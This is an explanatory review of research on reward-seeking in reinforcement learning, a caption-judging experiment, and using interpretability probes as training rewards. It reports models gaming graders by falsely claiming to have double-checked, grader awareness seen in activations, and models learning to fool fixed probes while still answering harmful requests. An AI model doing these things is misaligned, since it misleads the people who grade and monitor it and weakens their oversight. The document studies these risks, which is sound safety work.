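Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as developers use more reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader rewards raises the score under almost any scoring rule. If the grading were perfect, a reward-seeking model would behave the same as one that simply did the task well, and training would favour neither, but the reward-seeking model can score higher wherever the grading is imperfect.

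Suppose a grader gives credit for a recheck only if the answer mentions one, so a model that rechecks silently gets nothing extra. A model that works out this rule can add "I have double-checked this" and get the credit, whether or not it checked. Training then reinforces the reasoning that led it to add the sentence. The model doesn't need a hidden goal or a desire for reward to do this, only some knowledge of how graders work, which it can learn from the text it was first trained on.

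The o3 results fit this argument but don't prove it. The gap clearly grew on two of the four main coding tests, but the evidence on the other two was mixed. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better or reasoning for longer, and concluded that none adequately accounted for the change.

### Captions for a human or an AI judge

People also adapt their work to the judge they expect. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to write captions for 20 pictures of daily life. They told about half the writers that a graduate student would judge the captions, and the rest that ChatGPT would. Both groups were asked for interesting, effortful and accurate captions. A caption in the top 30% for its picture earned a dollar. ChatGPT and three graduate students then scored every caption out of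 9, whichever judge the writer had expected.

| Average result | Writers expecting a human | Writers expecting ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Score from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Score from graduate students | 4.97 | 5.07 |
| Length in characters | 229 | 251 |
| Time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |

ChatGPT's scores suggest that people wrote better captions for a human judge, and the graduate students' scores suggest the opposite. Part of the disagreement arises because the students gave higher scores to captions containing pasted text, which the researchers treated as a sign of outside help. When the researchers analysed captions with and without pasted text separately, the students' scores for the two groups of writers did not differ significantly.

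An extra 100 characters also raised a caption's score by about 1 point from the students and 0.5 points from ChatGPT. The writers expecting ChatGPT wrote 22 more characters on average, which added about 0.22 points to their scores from the students. Without that addition, their lead of 0.10 becomes a deficit of about 0.12. At equal length, the writers who expected a human judge therefore scored higher with both the students and ChatGPT.

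Almog and colleagues conclude that people may take more care when they write for a human. But the expected judge also affected how much people wrote, and the extra details in a longer caption may have taken effort, so comparing captions of equal length removes part of the effect. The experiment shows that the expected judge changes the work, but whether the change counts as an improvement depends on who scores the work and how the analysis accounts for length.

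### How a probe becomes a reward

A model's internal activity can contain information that its text doesn't. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. These signs appeared even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

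A language model internally represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, that estimates from these numbers whether some property is present. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to make fewer false claims. They did the work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

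The researchers collected long answers to questions about subjects such as biology, law and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims and checked them by searching the web. The researchers used the results as labels for two probes, one that finds each claim in an answer and one that estimates the probability that the claim is false.

When the second probe flags a claim, the system asks Gemma in a separate conversation whether to keep, retract or correct it, and to write a suitable reply. Two more probes supply the reward. One estimates the probability that a retraction properly deals with the mistake, and the other does the same for corrections. The system multiplies the relevant estimate by scores for readability and staying on topic:

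reward = probe's estimate × readability × relevance

A correction that scores 0.8 on the probe therefore earns 0.8 if it gets full marks for the other two qualities, and 0.4 if its readability score is 0.5 instead.

The full system reduced false claims by 58% compared with the original Gemma. After training, it used the probes again to choose the best of 32 replies to each flagged claim. Ten percentage points of the reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, and 13 came from retractions and corrections. The other 35 came from inserting these replies into the answer while Gemma was still writing it, which led to fewer mistakes in the rest of the answer.

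Training on the probes' rewards therefore accounts for only part of the 58%. Without inserted replies, the trained model's reduction was 31%, and the untrained model did about as well with the error-detecting probes and inserted replies. The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't become more accurate by saying less. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, while using Gemini with web searches would have cost an estimated $344,064.

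Gemini also judged the final results, so any errors it made in labelling could recur in the evaluation. The researchers checked samples of its verdicts by hand to reduce this risk.

### Training can change what a probe reads

The main objection to using probes in training is that a model may learn to hide a fault from the probe instead of correcting it, and developers would then lose a tool for inspecting the model. Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's version: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Byrnes agrees that the practice deserves its bad reputation, but he defends some forms of it.

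Prasad and colleagues respond that their reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes each reply, not those of the model being trained. Training can't alter the copy, so the model has to change its text to get a higher reward. It could still learn wording that fools the probes, which is one reason for the readability and relevance scores. But checks with Gemini confirmed that the model made fewer false claims. The reward probes also chose replies about equally well when they read the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's. Prasad and colleagues accept that further training might change this.

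The frozen copy processes only text, so by Byrnes's definition, using it still rewards visible behaviour. It can check facts with little compute, but it can't detect care that left no trace in the text.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a riskier approach, which trains a model against probes that read its activations. When the researchers kept the probes fixed, models learned to satisfy them while still complying with harmful requests. When they updated the probes after each training step, harmful answers became much less common. The same method raised the honesty score of another model, Qwen3-14B, from 0.47 to as much as 0.75 on a test of whether it contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. After training, new probes could still detect dishonesty almost perfectly.

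Answers that passed the probes were not always good. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas, which was harmless but less honest than a plain refusal would have been. In the harmfulness experiments, many other answers were garbled.

Results also depend on the training method. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), toxicity remained detectable after training on preferences between pairs of replies, but not after training that used the probe's score more directly. Wong, Engels and Nanda found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) that probes that are accurate before training can fail when used as penalties during reinforcement learning, though better design helps.

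Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that researchers should study training methods that use model internals, despite the risk to inspection tools. He thinks leading developers would find it very hard to rebuild their training systems around these methods, so early research is less likely to lead straight to careless use.

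### Probes for attentiveness and restraint

*Features as Rewards* demonstrates a reward for factual accuracy. Other studies have used probes to train models against toxicity, flattery, deception, harmful answers and reward hacking. None of these studies trained a model to be attentive or restrained. Prasad and colleagues suggest targeting needlessly long code and reasoning in future work, which would be closer to training restraint, but they haven't tested it.

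One difficulty is finding labels. Gemini can label a factual claim by looking it up. To train a probe for attentiveness, researchers would need examples in which they knew whether the model had noticed something. Planted situations could supply some. If an agent tidying a folder asks what to do with the only copy of a password, it has noticed the file. If it leaves the file alone and says nothing, researchers can't tell from its behaviour whether it noticed. They could train a probe on the clear cases and apply it to the silent ones, but they would need other evidence to know whether the probe was right.
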